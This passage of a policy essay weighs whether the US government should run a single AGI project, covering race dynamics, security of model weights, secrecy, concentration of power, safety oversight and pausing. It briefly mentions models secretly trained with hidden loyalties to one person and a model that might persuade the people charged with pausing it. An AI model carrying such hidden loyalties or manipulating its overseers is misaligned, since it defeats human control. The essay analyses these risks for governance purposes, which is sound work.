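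A state project might still increase the American lead by pooling the companies' chips, and a larger lead would leave more time for safety. Forethought thinks China might respond by merging its own labs, stealing more technology, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, so the lead might not grow.

Katzke and Futerman think that the two countries could avoid the race altogether, because each would prefer that neither built superintelligence. They illustrate this with a game in which a country scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Let p be the chance that the other side will hold back, and W the score for racing alone. Holding back is the better choice when

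10p > Wp + (1 − p), which means p > 1 ÷ (11 − W).

If a country's leaders value winning at 2 (W = 2), the country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If they value winning at 9, it should hold back only if it thinks that chance is better than even, and at 10 or more it should race whatever it expects its rival to do. The case for cooperation therefore depends on leaders believing that winning would be almost as dangerous as losing. Katzke and Futerman believe this, but Aschenbrenner does not.

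### Protecting the weights

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security alone justifies a state project. A company probably cannot keep its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service without extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, which the government knows how to provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders cannot check that claim. The report also warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

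A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. But Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project could have as many vulnerable buildings and employees as the companies it replaced. The project might therefore protect model weights better from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the resources for a serious attempt to steal them and would want them more than before.

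A spy like Klaus Fuchs would do more damage in an AI project than in the Manhattan Project, because the stolen files would be the finished AI. Katzke and Futerman add that severe security would put off some of the best researchers, and that gathering everything in one place would give an enemy a single target. The government could get most of the benefit without a merger by requiring strict security at several companies and helping them pay for it.

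### What secrecy would hide

Staff at AI companies can still resign and explain why. Jacob Coxon recently quit Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as the journalist Spencer Ackerman recounts in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). An employee of a classified project could go to prison for giving details. Joseph Rotblat never told his colleagues at Los Alamos his real reason for leaving.

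A secret project would also lose the help of outsiders who find faults by accident. When a company releases a model, rival companies, academics and millions of users see how it behaves, and some notice things its makers missed. Few people outside a state project could test its models or would have the skill to expose malpractice. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for reactors, because engineers knew broadly how a reactor could fail.

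Some officials can investigate secret government projects using powers that the public lacks. Inspectors general, the internal auditors of American agencies, can subpoena documents and take complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish the reports within 60 days, apart from material that could endanger national security. Companies can choose how much to show their outside evaluators unless the law requires more. But an inspector who finds a problem reports it to the same government that wants the project to succeed, and few auditors could judge whether a safety method works.

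### Who would control it

Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as superintelligence. He says American courts, laws and military norms have restrained armed force for more than two centuries, while the special boards that AI labs set up "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. He also points out that society does not control nuclear weapons by letting many companies own them.

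Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's worry about executives, but she gives the best reply to his argument. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision. A state AGI project could likewise put one person in control, which is the weakness Aschenbrenner sees in the companies.

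AI would make this weakness more serious. Presidents have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and some of these people can refuse. Aschenbrenner notes that the head of a private lab could attempt a coup without employees' help, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. A president who controlled the same systems would not need people's cooperation either. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers the same advantage over their own country. Forethought worries about hidden loyalties, where someone secretly trains a model to serve one person. These would be harder to detect if no rival project had experts to look for them.

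Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both government ownership and milder steps such as taking shares. He expects that companies would spend their effort pleasing politicians and that officials would influence what the models tell people. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. This is good evidence that officials would use their influence for politics, but Thierer does not address the risk of losing control of AI. The industries he says stagnated under regulation, airlines and broadcasting, are ones where mistakes could be corrected later.

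On the left, Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies without payment, though the Constitution requires compensation. He sees this as a matter of popular sovereignty. He says that a bill Anthropic has drafted would let a model kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, or cause up to $1 billion in damage, before regulators could block it. This is a hostile reading, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. The threshold does show how much harm to others a company is willing to accept before regulators can block its model. Ackerman also complains that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but confiscation by the same state could complete that process.

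Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose nationalizing the companies only if investors abandon them. They argue that public ownership could align the models to democratic values instead of profit. The founders of both companies feared what businesses such as Google and Meta would do with AI, then gave in to the same market incentives. Good intentions are therefore not enough in a company, but a government also has incentives, and voters can correct them only if they know what the project is doing.

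Concentration of power seems to be the strongest objection to a single state project. A government could write checks into the project's rules, but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it became powerful enough. Competing companies limit one another regardless of what officials want.

### Who would do the safety work

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept "reduced freedom to leave". Many would work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The government would first have to decide whom to admit. Hendrycks and colleagues say a large fraction of the top researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals, and excluding them would reduce the number of people who understand the problem.

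Researchers would also lose the kind of bargaining power that let Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher refuse military discipline at Los Alamos. An AI researcher who dislikes one lab's safety practices can now move to another, but would have nowhere comparable to go if the government merged the labs.

The government could pay for safety research that has no commercial value. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving each approach to alignment its own team, because nobody knows which will work. She also proposes a formal way to object, based on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American civilian reactors. Three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would have to review and settle the complaint. The objector could stay anonymous by having a colleague present the case, and could appeal the decision. Such a procedure would have helped Leo Szilard, whose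 petition had to pass through the Army. But agencies have sometimes punished staff who used such channels, despite rules against retaliation.

Existing law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove for an unprecedented risk. Hastings-Woodhouse favours a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

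### The power to stop

A single project could stop more completely than a group of companies, because one order, like Nixon's order on germ weapons, would halt all of the country's most advanced AI training.

The government might not want to order a pause. Forethought points out that if officials justify the project as a way to beat China, they will find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. Katzke and Futerman give an example of the reasoning that would follow. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not, and consider the two outcomes equally bad. They would go ahead, accepting on behalf of everyone on Earth a risk more than 30,000 times higher than the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic test.

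Private labs are not obviously more careful than a government would be. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and still works there. But a government can make a company stop, while only Congress, the courts or the voters can make the government stop its own project. To do so, they would need to know about the danger, and the wartime Congress knew very little about the atomic bomb.

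Stopping an AGI project would also achieve less than stopping a biological weapons program did, because the government would still have the models it had already trained, and so would anyone who had copied them.

### Design choices that would change the answer

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance to work out how a state project could reduce these risks. The table lists some of the features she proposes, with the main difficulty of each in the last column.

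| Proposed feature | Existing model | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any technician can halt a training run, but longer pauses need senior approval | Toyota workers can stop the production line | A spy could use it to cause delay |
| Urgent warnings go at once to the president, auditors and project leaders | An American intelligence alert system, which cut delivery from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year | Staff must first recognise the danger |
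| A civilian board can refuse new training runs | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where one party can hold at most three of five seats | The existing board can only advise, so Congress would have to give this one binding powers |
| Teams must prove that a model is safe before each new stage | Reactor designers must show that a large meltdown is rarer than once in 10,000 years | Nobody can yet prove this for much stronger models |
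| A special inspector general checks the project | The inspectors for Afghan reconstruction and the bank rescue | Few people understand both auditing and AI |
| A separate office judges how far rivals have got | The Pentagon's former Office of Net Assessment | Officials may still prefer alarming estimates |
| A less secret team develops ways to verify treaties | The joint Soviet-American nuclear test experiment of 1988 | Inspectors cannot see what a data centre has been computing |

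She would also keep whoever carries out the pause away from the model, in case it learns to persuade people. She wants a fixed limit on how much AI systems may speed up research, because people could not review work moving thirty times faster.

The board is the most important feature, provided that Congress creates it by law and the president cannot easily dismiss its members. The physicists who advised on using the atomic bomb had no binding vote. But Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety, and her proposals do not address the danger of concentrated power. A project with all of these features might stay in control of its AI and still give one president far too much power.

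Other choices would address that problem better. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, and would bring in allied governments, partly as a check on American power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea of several governments building AGI together. More partners would make it harder for one leader to seize control, but would also give spies more ways in. Forethought's 2024 note suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, so that the public would not depend on officials for access. The government could also leave two or three labs in private hands, under common security rules and a regulator with power to halt training. That would give up some of the advantage of a single project but keep rivals who could expose one another.

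A government that promised to share the benefits of AGI, opened its data centres to inspection and offered to pause if others did would give China less reason to sabotage its project than one that promised dominance. China might not believe such promises, so work on verification should start before the project does.

These rules would also slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models far beyond today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to wait for scientific breakthroughs. A government that took over the labs after a serious accident might be able to defend this delay to voters, but one that did so to beat China would be under pressure to drop the rules as soon as they held the project up.
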